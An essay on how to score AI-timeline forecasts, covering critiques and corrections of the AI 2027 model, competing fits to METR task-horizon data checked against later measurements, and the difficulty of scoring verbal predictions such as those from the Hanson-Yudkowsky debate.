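titotal, a computational physicist, tested the simulation by running it backwards. According to its equation for research speed, AI progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times the normal 2024 pace. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster than it would have been without them, and on that view the speed could never have been below 1. With this slowdown included, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements altogether. The exponential version came closer but was still not a strong fit.

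The superexponential curve was also strangely insensitive to its starting point. The horizon becomes infinite after $T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, whatever it is today. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in 2026. The threshold hardly matters either. Lifland's is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but before any research speed-up, that adds less than 8 months on the superexponential curve, compared with 28 months on an exponential curve with the same first doubling time.

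titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, the growth rate rose by a fixed amount each year. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. To show how much room this leaves, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and endorsed none of them.

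| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster, and the earliest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth has been speeding up gradually since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
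| Recent growth is a last burst before a plateau at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal considered a model with nine or more parameters indefensible when METR's series had only 11 points. AIC and BIC would penalize such a model heavily if its parameters had been fitted to the data, but most were chosen by judgement. The penalty for complexity then belongs in the prior, where it is much harder to calculate.

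### The replies

Lifland and his colleagues traced most of the poor match to a bug. They had meant the speed-up from AI research tools to grow by a constant percentage, from 10% in 2025 to 750% with superhuman coders, so that halfway along, research would run at 1.87 times the normal pace. The code instead applied constant percentage growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point and multipliers below 1 for past dates. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched the old horizons much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. They admitted that the good match was partly luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it, which would have revealed the bug.

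This is the clearest practical success for retrodiction in the dispute. Correcting the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months, to a later date. That correction, fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few improvements by the forecasters moved the median in Lifland's version of the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. Its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. They also conceded that a graph they had shared widely, which showed METR's data on a steep curve, didn't come from the model and contained a separate bug.

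They rejected the objection about nanoseconds. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. The arithmetic supports this, since fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and if each of those doublings took 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken 16 years and the infinite horizon would be 163 years away. But the simulation treated the two inputs as independent, so a user could easily change one without the other and get a nonsensical forecast.

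They also defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument also appears in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. A horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that could do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable and pointed out that the authors had doubted it in their own write-up. Success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer, even for a superhuman system.

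Even if the argument is right, it only applies to the end of the curve, because horizons could double at a steady rate until shortly before that date. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, which is beyond anything METR has measured. He and his colleagues agreed that the data so far are not strong evidence for superexponential growth, but said they aren't strong evidence against it either.

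### Judgement inside a model

titotal thinks that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without a strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data. Lifland answered that they can't avoid relying on some forecast. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school is betting on a date for AGI even if they refuse to name one, and he would rather use a flawed model together with intuition than intuition alone. If he left out a factor he thought important, he would have to adjust the result for it by hand anyway, and he considers it more transparent to put the guess in the code.

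The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench. They guessed a ceiling of 2.0 and estimated the best human score at 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached it already. Lifland thought that result absurd because reference solutions to the problems scored 1.0, far above the fitted ceiling, and he was right to use that knowledge. But titotal also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve implied. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these dates, and he clarified the write-up.

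A guessed ceiling is part of the model, and anyone can score the resulting curve, but that score doesn't apply to dates entered by hand. Lifland accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model, and the group dropped RE-Bench from the model's successor.

The group's successor model, released in December 2025, is based more closely on past data. The horizon now depends on effective compute instead of the date, and the group reconstructed how effective compute had grown in earlier years. Each doubling of the horizon requires a fixed fraction of the growth in effective compute that the previous doubling required, with a central value of 0.92. The group ruled out 0.7 partly because it fit past horizons badly. To check the equation for research speed, the group used six people's estimates of how much each past system sped up AI research. These estimates are opinions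 too, but the six forecasters made them before looking at the model's output for the same years. The group gives little weight to horizons from before GPT-3.5 because it thinks the very short tasks are a different kind of test. That choice discounts much of the data that could be evidence against a superexponential curve.

Past data can rule out a value of 0.7, but they can't distinguish 0.92 from 1, which would mean no acceleration. They therefore can't settle the disagreement described in the group's 2026 update. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the group's model.

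### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had reported that a fitted sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the task horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

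The difference comes largely from the scale. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a system with a horizon of 2 seconds and one with a horizon of 2 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, minimising the squared error. A 5-minute error therefore counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5 minutes, as for GPT-5. As a result, the systems from 2025 determine almost the entire curve.

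A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. A sigmoid with that ceiling and inflection, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 6 seconds in March 2023. METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is off by only about 5 minutes, but that is a factor of 50. For GPT-2, the curve gives a few millionths of a second, while METR measured 2 seconds.

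The sigmoid's typical error in the horizon itself was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve was fitted to minimise a different error. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

Their other argument rests on a proposed mechanism, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from training it to reason step by step, and each factor follows its own sigmoid. The product can look exponential for a long time if a new technology takes over when an earlier one levels off. They prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids, but in that version the growth rate falls each time a technology levels off, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model avoids this mismatch because the reasoning boost begins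 abruptly, with o1-preview in September 2024. It puts the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a refutation, and say that further growth depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not use a sigmoid because horizons show no sign of slowing and the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

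Evidence against a ceiling near 200 minutes was already accumulating when the paper appeared in early February 2026. The previous December, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the 95% range of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' data ended just before that system.

### The curves against later measurements

Later in February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster who extrapolated from that figure with the 207-day doubling time would have expected 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6.

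The table shows scores for this forecast and three others. The scores for the AI 2027 curves apply the growth rates to the 50% horizon, since Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons double at almost the same rate. They exclude any speed-up from AI research. The sigmoid is the reconstruction above. The penalties assume that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a typical size of a factor of two, and include only the bits beyond those a perfect prediction would receive.

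| Curve | Prediction (hours) | Too low by a factor of | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with inflection in June 2025 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| METR's 207-day exponential | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| AI 2027's exponential | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| AI 2027's superexponential | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The sigmoid and the exponential it was supposed to replace predicted nearly the same task horizon, about a quarter of the observed value. The sigmoid's failure is worse because it was fitted to nine more months of data and levels off below the observed value. A sigmoid with a much higher ceiling is still possible.

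The new measurement favors AI 2027's superexponential over METR's exponential by 2.2 bits, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the superexponential's faster first doubling. Against an exponential with the same first doubling, the advantage is only 0.3 bits, or about 1.25 to 1. If typical errors were a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the odds would rise to about 400 to 1 and 2.4 to 1, respectively. The measurement is therefore strong evidence that growth was faster than the long-run trend, but almost no evidence that each doubling is shorter than the last.

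A comparison that starts from one system can mislead, so the following values for February 2026 are extrapolated from METR's revised horizons for other, earlier systems, assuming that horizons double every 207 days.

| Starting system | Horizon at release | Implied for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 3.2 hours |
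| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 6.6 hours |

Every forecast is too low, though by widely varying amounts. This remains true after METR's correction in March 2026 of a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Taking 20% off the 12 hours would still leave three times the horizon extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the old trend. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, so it can't explain why the forecasts were too low.

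A METR employee was surprised too, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old trend implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. An exponential with METR's 89-day doubling time would have given about 15 hours for February 2026, but METR calculated that rate from systems released up to November 2025, so a forecaster a year earlier couldn't have used it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up so much of the computing budget that it can no longer expand as quickly.

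The fastest curves have also failed. Two of titotal's six curves, one of them AI 2027's own superexponential with the bug included, put the 80% horizon at 1.5 months (about 250 hours) by mid-2026. The record METR published in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have needed six more doublings within a couple of months. It had grown from 15 minutes in February 2025, which is 3.6 doublings at about four months each. That rate is closest to the "new normal".

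*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) runs a similar dated check on the horizon trend, but cautions that such a test can't validate the future path. It follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out systems with 50% horizons above 16 hours. Excluding unreliable measurements is sensible, but it removes the systems most likely to support a faster curve.

The 16-hour limit is now the main obstacle to telling the curves apart. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a notice that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. Nguyen and Fithian describe that as the end of the plot. AI 2027's superexponential starts at 1 hour in February 2025 and reaches 16 hours after 15.5 months. The exponential with the same first doubling is then at 10.8 hours, so the measurements become unreliable just as the two curves begin to separate. By May 2027 the superexponential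 would be at 415 hours and the exponential at 64. METR would need tasks that take people weeks to see which was closer. Its current set has 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and it has timed people on only 5 of them.

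## Scoring models that are stated only in words

Anyone can use a growth curve's equation to calculate what it predicted for February 2026, but many influential views about the future of AI are based only on explanations in words of how intelligence works or how technologies develop. An informal model like this has no score, because neither its description length nor the probability it gave to past events has a definite value.

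### Short sentences and short programs

Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* discusses a joke by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein that the simplest explanation for anything is that a witch living nearby did it. The sentence "a witch did it" is short because the speaker and the listener already share the word "witch" and everything it stands for. Replacing the sentence with a made-up word such as "Fnord" wouldn't make the explanation simpler, because the speaker would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord" means.

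Measuring length in a programming language instead of English can change which of two explanations counts as simpler. Most people find it easier to explain lightning by an angry god than by Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. But a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far shorter than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. Anger seems simple to us only because we don't see the brain circuits that produce it.

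Saying that a witch did it also doesn't shorten the description of the data. If ten coin tosses come out as 0101010101, someone who tells a friend that a witch did it still has to list all ten digits. If the fair coin takes 2 bits to describe and the witch takes 20, adding 10 bits for the digits gives total scores of 12 and 30 bits. One reader objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a neat pattern than a random-looking one. If she alternates the digits half the time and starts with 0 or 1 equally often, this sequence has a probability of about 1/4. But a program that follows the same rule without a witch gives it the same probability and doesn't need the 20 bits that describe her.

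Another commenter on *Occam's Razor* defended measuring simplicity in English, arguing that Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify which universal language to use and that a human language contains useful assumptions about its speakers' environment. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats one programming language as the standard. But even if everyone agreed to count English words, a sentence still wouldn't specify how to calculate probabilities. "AI progress depends on a few deep insights" has only eight words, but to turn it into a program, somebody would have to define an insight, decide how often insights occur and specify how much each one improves AI. Different people would write very different programs, and the sentence doesn't determine which is right.

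### Likelihoods chosen after the fact

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming but insists that nobody can know when. Whenever the market drops, he reminds everyone that he warned them.

Suppose the market drops sharply in one month out of twenty. A rival forecaster who gave each month a 5% chance of a drop gets a total penalty of 5.7 bits. The pundit's penalty depends on what his warnings meant.

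| Meaning of the pundit's warnings | Total penalty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5% every month | 5.7 |
| 50% every month | 20.0 |
| 50% in the month of the drop, 5% in the others | 2.4 |

The pundit can beat the rival only under the last interpretation, which nobody could have arrived at before the drop. He could still choose it honestly, because he may remember being more worried that month.

The outcome can be as vague as the probability. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even a question about how much work machines have taken over can be hard to settle. Portable music players, for example, gave people a different way to listen to music without automating concert halls.

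Some views can't gain or lose support from evidence for a long time. Sempere gives the example of people who expect AI to behave well until it suddenly turns on humanity, but don't have strong enough views about the years before that to bet on them. If two rival models give the same probabilities to all events before the catastrophe, their likelihood ratio stays at 1 until it occurs.

### Detail and plausibility

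Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, although it can only make the story less probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments on this mistake, which they called the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best known, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They then had to say which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and for any two claims $A$ and $B$,

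$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still made the mistake.

Another of their experiments avoided this ambiguity by giving each person only one of the two statements. Some of the 115 participants, all professional forecasters at a conference in 1982, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension,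 so the combination seemed more than three times as likely.

It is easy to make the same mistake with detailed predictions about future technology. Yudkowsky, in *Disappointment in the Future*, quotes a long list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, including roads that guide cars and telephones with high-resolution moving images, and asks where Kurzweil got "all these burdensome details". If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

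Details aren't a fault in a model that states its probabilities. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten details, a rival gives each 50%, and all ten turn out to be right, the forecaster scores 6.8 bits more than the rival. People who are merely impressed by a detailed story give its author that credit before they know whether the details are right.

The economist Robin Hanson commented on the Kurzweil list that scoring a forecast requires a probability for each item and another forecast of the same items to compare it with. If the author doesn't state probabilities, readers have to guess them. At the time, Hanson and Yudkowsky were having a long public debate about AI in which neither stated many probabilities.

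### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc

The debate began in 2008 and was mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen at some point, and that it would take only weeks or even hours. Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy, so that no single project would get far ahead.

They also disagreed about Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat's team had been entering by hand as logical statements since the 1980s. Lenat believed AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents. He predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge" and was hopeless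 as a route to general intelligence.

Large language models learned from ordinary writing and did not need Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, judged each disagreement by asking whose view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. It concluded that Yudkowsky was obviously right about Cyc.

A person is less surprised by an outcome if he gave it a higher probability, but neither man stated any probabilities. The table shows four invented pairs of probabilities they could have given in 2008 to what then happened. Each pair is compatible with what they wrote.

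| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, if both are confident | 10% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Which comes first, if both are unsure | 30% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Which comes first, and whether it comes by 2023 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| The same, if Yudkowsky has more doubts about text | 5% | 3% | −0.7 |

The first row treats Hanson's prediction as firm and assumes that Yudkowsky expected AI to learn from ordinary writing instead. Yudkowsky then leads by 9 to 1. But Hanson also wrote that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to work on first, and Yudkowsky's certainty that Cyc would fail didn't commit him to any view about learning from text. In the second row, Yudkowsky's lead falls to about 1.7 to 1.

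The last two rows also cover whether either kind of AI would exist by 2023. Hanson might have given 15% to AI based on Cyc, 5% to AI based on ordinary writing and 80% to neither. Yudkowsky might have given almost nothing to Cyc, 5% to ordinary writing and 95% to neither. He would then have been right that Cyc would not lead to AI, but as surprised by language models as Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives this reading some support by quoting a later remark by Yudkowsky that GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than he had been arguing for.

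Hanson could claim that his prediction came true. Cyc has its own software for reasoning from its database, and it still has paying customers. If that software counts as an AI that can use Cyc, then one came before language models. He probably meant other AI systems, but the sentence doesn't specify that.

### Other predictions from the debate

The review gives Yudkowsky a little more credit for expecting AI to arrive before simulations of whole human brains. It decides three other questions in Hanson's favour.

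Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would be too different in design to easily share what they had learned or use one another's improvements. In practice, most developers adopted the same basic design, so an improvement to one system often helps others. He also estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, so someone who shared his view would have been surprised by how much computing power later progress required.

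Readers of the review disagreed with some of these verdicts. One thought that Yudkowsky had won on sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch, which someone with Hanson's view would find very surprising. Another doubted that computing power was so important, and suggested that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's AI papers than from today's chips.

One question the review left undecided was whether AI would need the knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries, as Hanson believed. GPT-4 fits Hanson's view, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But in 2017 AlphaGo Zero had already learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that it was only weak evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow systems to improve quickly.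 His reply may be fair, but "allowed" could mean a probability of 5% or 50%, a difference of 3.3 bits.

Yudkowsky also recalled arguing in the debate that people design cars without having a part of the brain for it, which suggests that a general design can handle many tasks. The reviewer searched the record for words such as "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument.

According to the review, Hanson did slightly better overall, but someone who gave a lot of weight to Cyc could call it a draw. In a Bayesian score, these weights follow from how confident each person was, so nobody chooses them separately. If Yudkowsky gains 3.2 bits on Cyc and Hanson gains 0.7 bits on each of the three questions he won, Yudkowsky leads by about 1 bit, or 2 to 1. If the 3.2 and 0.7 are swapped, Hanson leads by nearly 9 bits, or more than 400 to 1. Both totals treat the questions as independent, although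 the two about sharing are closely related.

According to the review, Hanson warned in the debate that people can't tell a real retrodiction from an explanation they have fitted to the facts, so they should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. He preferred standard economics for that reason, and the review finds that his economic predictions held up well. His prediction about Cyc, which came from a theory of intelligence, did much worse.

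### The dispute over track records

In April 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer, and they did so again in May, after DeepMind released Gato. Yudkowsky commented that he hadn't changed his view, and that other people were slowly moving in predictable directions that he had "jumped ahead of 6 years earlier".

Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky was implying he had a good track record when he didn't. A real track record requires forecasts published in advance, with clear outcomes, stated probabilities and enough questions to rule out luck. By that standard, Yudkowsky's claim that he had come off better than Hanson in their debate didn't count toward one.

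Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and a month later it did. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it. To show how easy such a prediction was, another commenter, artifex, gave an 80% chance that the median for a separate Metaculus question, about general AI, would move five years closer at some point in the next three years. If a shift on the weak-AGI question was equally likely, even someone who was certain of it would have gained only 0.32 bits. (The median for general AI later moved from 2036 to 2043 and back to 2038.)

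The Metaculus forecast may also have moved for reasons largely unrelated to Yudkowsky's view. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, changed his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, as the question required, and Gato combined them.

Zack M. Davis agreed with Jotto999, although he had cited Hanson's prediction about Cyc as a clear failure. He thought explaining afterwards why a view was "less surprised" was not much harder than explaining the view itself. Paul Christiano's attempt to judge the debate supports Davis. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate about how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be. But he also thought Yudkowsky's idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions of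 dollars. Oliver Habryka disagreed, because quite small teams had built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names in the credits for GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

Others thought Jotto999 was asking for too much. Kokotajlo pointed out that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Rob Bensinger argued that a person can reasonably think Metaculus is wrong about one very difficult question without claiming to be better at forecasting in general. He also pointed out that nearly everything people know comes from comparing ideas with past experience, and that they couldn't use this knowledge if they trusted only predictions recorded in advance.

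Bensinger is right that an informal comparison can be evidence, but the Cyc example shows that it can be weak evidence. Reasonable readings of the example ranged from 9:1 in favor of Yudkowsky to 1.7:1 in favor of Hanson. Someone who can't choose between these readings should change their mind only slightly.

Yudkowsky avoided stating probabilities because he worried that the numbers he gave would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at giving probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

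Yudkowsky and Christiano made one bet with explicit probabilities. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. If those results meet the terms of the bet, Yudkowsky gains 1 bit on Christiano, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. If no system had succeeded, Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits.

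### Code with intuitive parameters

Some models fall between a verbal theory and a complete set of rules. The AI 2027 timelines model, for example, exists as code, but its authors chose most of the parameters by judgement. Anyone can score a published version, because it has a definite length and gives definite probabilities. But that score doesn't apply to the method that produced the numbers, since the method includes the authors' judgement. To find out what the method would have predicted in 2020, we would need to know what values the same people would have chosen then.

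The length of the code therefore understates how complex the method is. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the parameters to values he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030, roughly twenty years earlier than hers. The two versions use the same formulas and have almost the same length, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. The reasons for choosing one set of parameters over the other come from what Cotra and Kokotajlo know about AI, and a full description of either method would have to include that knowledge. Like the sentence about the witch, the code is short because people have to supply the complicated part themselves.

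A critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first, if the same spreadsheet could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, and said that he uses models to express, refine and sometimes change his own.

Putting a model into code or a spreadsheet makes it easier for other people to find mistakes, even if the model is built on guesses. Critics could run AI 2027's code backwards and change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, but they couldn't do either with Hanson's belief that knowledge matters more than design. Being easier to check doesn't make the guesses accurate, though.

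Another objection is that a single number can be more precise than the intuition behind it. Suppose an author has no reason to prefer 40 or 50 as the value of a parameter. One critic of the AI 2027 model argued that the author should then keep the whole range. This is more honest, but it can leave the score undecided. If the values in the range imply probabilities from 5% to 20% for the actual outcome, the penalty is anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3 bits. A rival that gave the outcome 10% has a penalty of 3.3 bits, so we can't say which model did better.

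### Making verbal models easier to score

Rivals could agree on a test in advance. If Hanson had given AI based on ordinary writing a 10% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 90%, a clear result would have favoured one of them by 3.2 bits. In practice, people find it hard to agree on such tests. Sempere notes that a long series of discussions about AI in late 2021, organised by Yudkowsky's institute, didn't lead to many large bets. Christiano had offered Yudkowsky several questions, but they agreed on only one bet, and Christiano expected its result to be mostly noise. He thought that people who bet quickly risk overlooking obvious problems with their own position, and that others are more likely to mock a loser than to praise a winner.

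Their bet could provide only weak evidence about which of them was right. If the true probability was 16%, Yudkowsky would gain an average of only 0.05 bits on Christiano from each question of this kind, so he would need about 60 independent questions to build up an expected lead of 3 bits. Rivals therefore need questions on which they disagree strongly, but such questions may not exist if their theories differ mainly about the distant future.

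Forecasters could also submit programs, sometimes called *scorable functions*, that calculate a probability for any date or set of conditions. For example, someone who thinks an event will probably happen this year could submit a function that starts at 90% in January and falls to 10% by December if the event hasn't happened. The probability can also depend on other conditions, such as how much companies spend on computing. Since the forecaster sets every probability in advance, nobody has to guess later what the theory implied.

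There is good evidence that this works for well-defined problems. The data-science website Kaggle runs competitions that score people's models on hidden data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores stock market models submitted by outsiders. But both provide the data and define exactly what to predict, so they don't show that someone like Hanson could turn a theory of intelligence into a function without losing much of what he meant.

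Hindsight would be less of a problem if the people judging a theory didn't know what had happened. They could read Hanson's and Yudkowsky's essays from 2008 and estimate what probability each view gave to later events. If their estimates differed widely, that would show how vague the essays were. Forecasters already practise on questions about the past whose answers they don't know, which some call *pastcasting*. Sempere considers it an imperfect substitute for waiting. Pastcasting would be especially difficult for AI, because people who know enough to understand the theories usually also know about ChatGPT. Judges who had never heard of it might misunderstand the essays for other reasons.

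Language models could help by translating a theory into code, though the evidence so far is little more than anecdotes. In one discussion, somebody forecast that life expectancy would continue its trend of the past twenty years, but with a cure for cancer around 2030. The cure would add three years of life in rich countries and, two years later, a year and a half in poorer ones. A language model turned a modified version of this forecast into a function that the user considered imperfect but usable. The original description gave no uncertainty for the date of the cure or the size of its effect, so anyone translating it would have to supply those numbers.

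A language model that translates an old theory into code may have been trained on text about what happened later. If its training data covers GPT-3, its translation of Hanson's view might assign a higher probability to AI that learns from ordinary writing than he would have in 2008. This isn't a problem for a new theory, as long as the author approves the code before the outcomes are known. Asking for several translations would show how much the theory leaves unspecified. If the translations gave the same event probabilities from 5% to 40%, the penalty could vary by 3 bits, and the author would have to say which translation was closest to what they meant.

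## What to believe when several models fit equally well

Suppose AI systems have a time horizon of 2 hours that has doubled every year so far, and two models both assume it will keep doing so. Under Model A, AGI arrives when the horizon reaches 64 hours, which is five doublings from now, in 2031. Under Model B, AGI requires a horizon of 65,536 hours, or about 33 working years, which takes fifteen doublings and puts its arrival in 2041.

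Both models give every past measurement the same probability, because the threshold has no effect until the horizon reaches it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times 1$$

Someone who favoured A by 4 to 1 before seeing the data still gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, and someone who favoured B by 4 to 1 still gives it 20%. A thousand more measurements before 2031 would give a more precise doubling time, but they wouldn't help choose between A and B, which have the same doubling time. Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed in much the same way about the threshold for a superhuman coder.

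Simplicity doesn't decide between A and B either. If we write the number of doublings in binary, five takes 3 digits and fifteen takes 4, so A's description is 1 bit shorter. But 33 working years is roughly a human career, and in a language with a short word for "career", B could have the shorter description.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that people who estimate the chance of AI killing everyone have several models that fit the evidence equally well. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value on the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the earth is canonical because astronomers agree on how asteroids move, and each new observation narrows the estimate. For AI, the essay claims, a precise figure mostly reflects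 the framework of the person who gives it.

The essay illustrates this with an exchange between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people use similar reasoning to welcome an incoming asteroid.

The argument's premise is that past data are *screened off* from the risk. Another year without a catastrophe fits a model in which AI later kills everyone just as well as one in which it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. According to the essay, even a thousand safe years wouldn't change this.

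Whether models of an AI catastrophe fit the past equally well depends on when they place the risk. If one model assigns a 5% chance of catastrophe to every year and another assigns 1%, each safe year favours the second model by 0.06 bits. Ten safe years favour it by only 1.5 to 1, but a thousand would favour it by about 60 bits. Models fit equally well if the danger in them begins only when AI reaches a level it hasn't reached yet.

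### Evidence about the present

One commenter replied that safe years are only a small part of the evidence. He imagined aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor, and who see one the size of the moon heading towards them. They could use physics and geology to work out what will happen. He thought arguments about AI similarly rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, all of which we can test today. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could therefore, he thought, settle the question from present information, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations building superintelligence.

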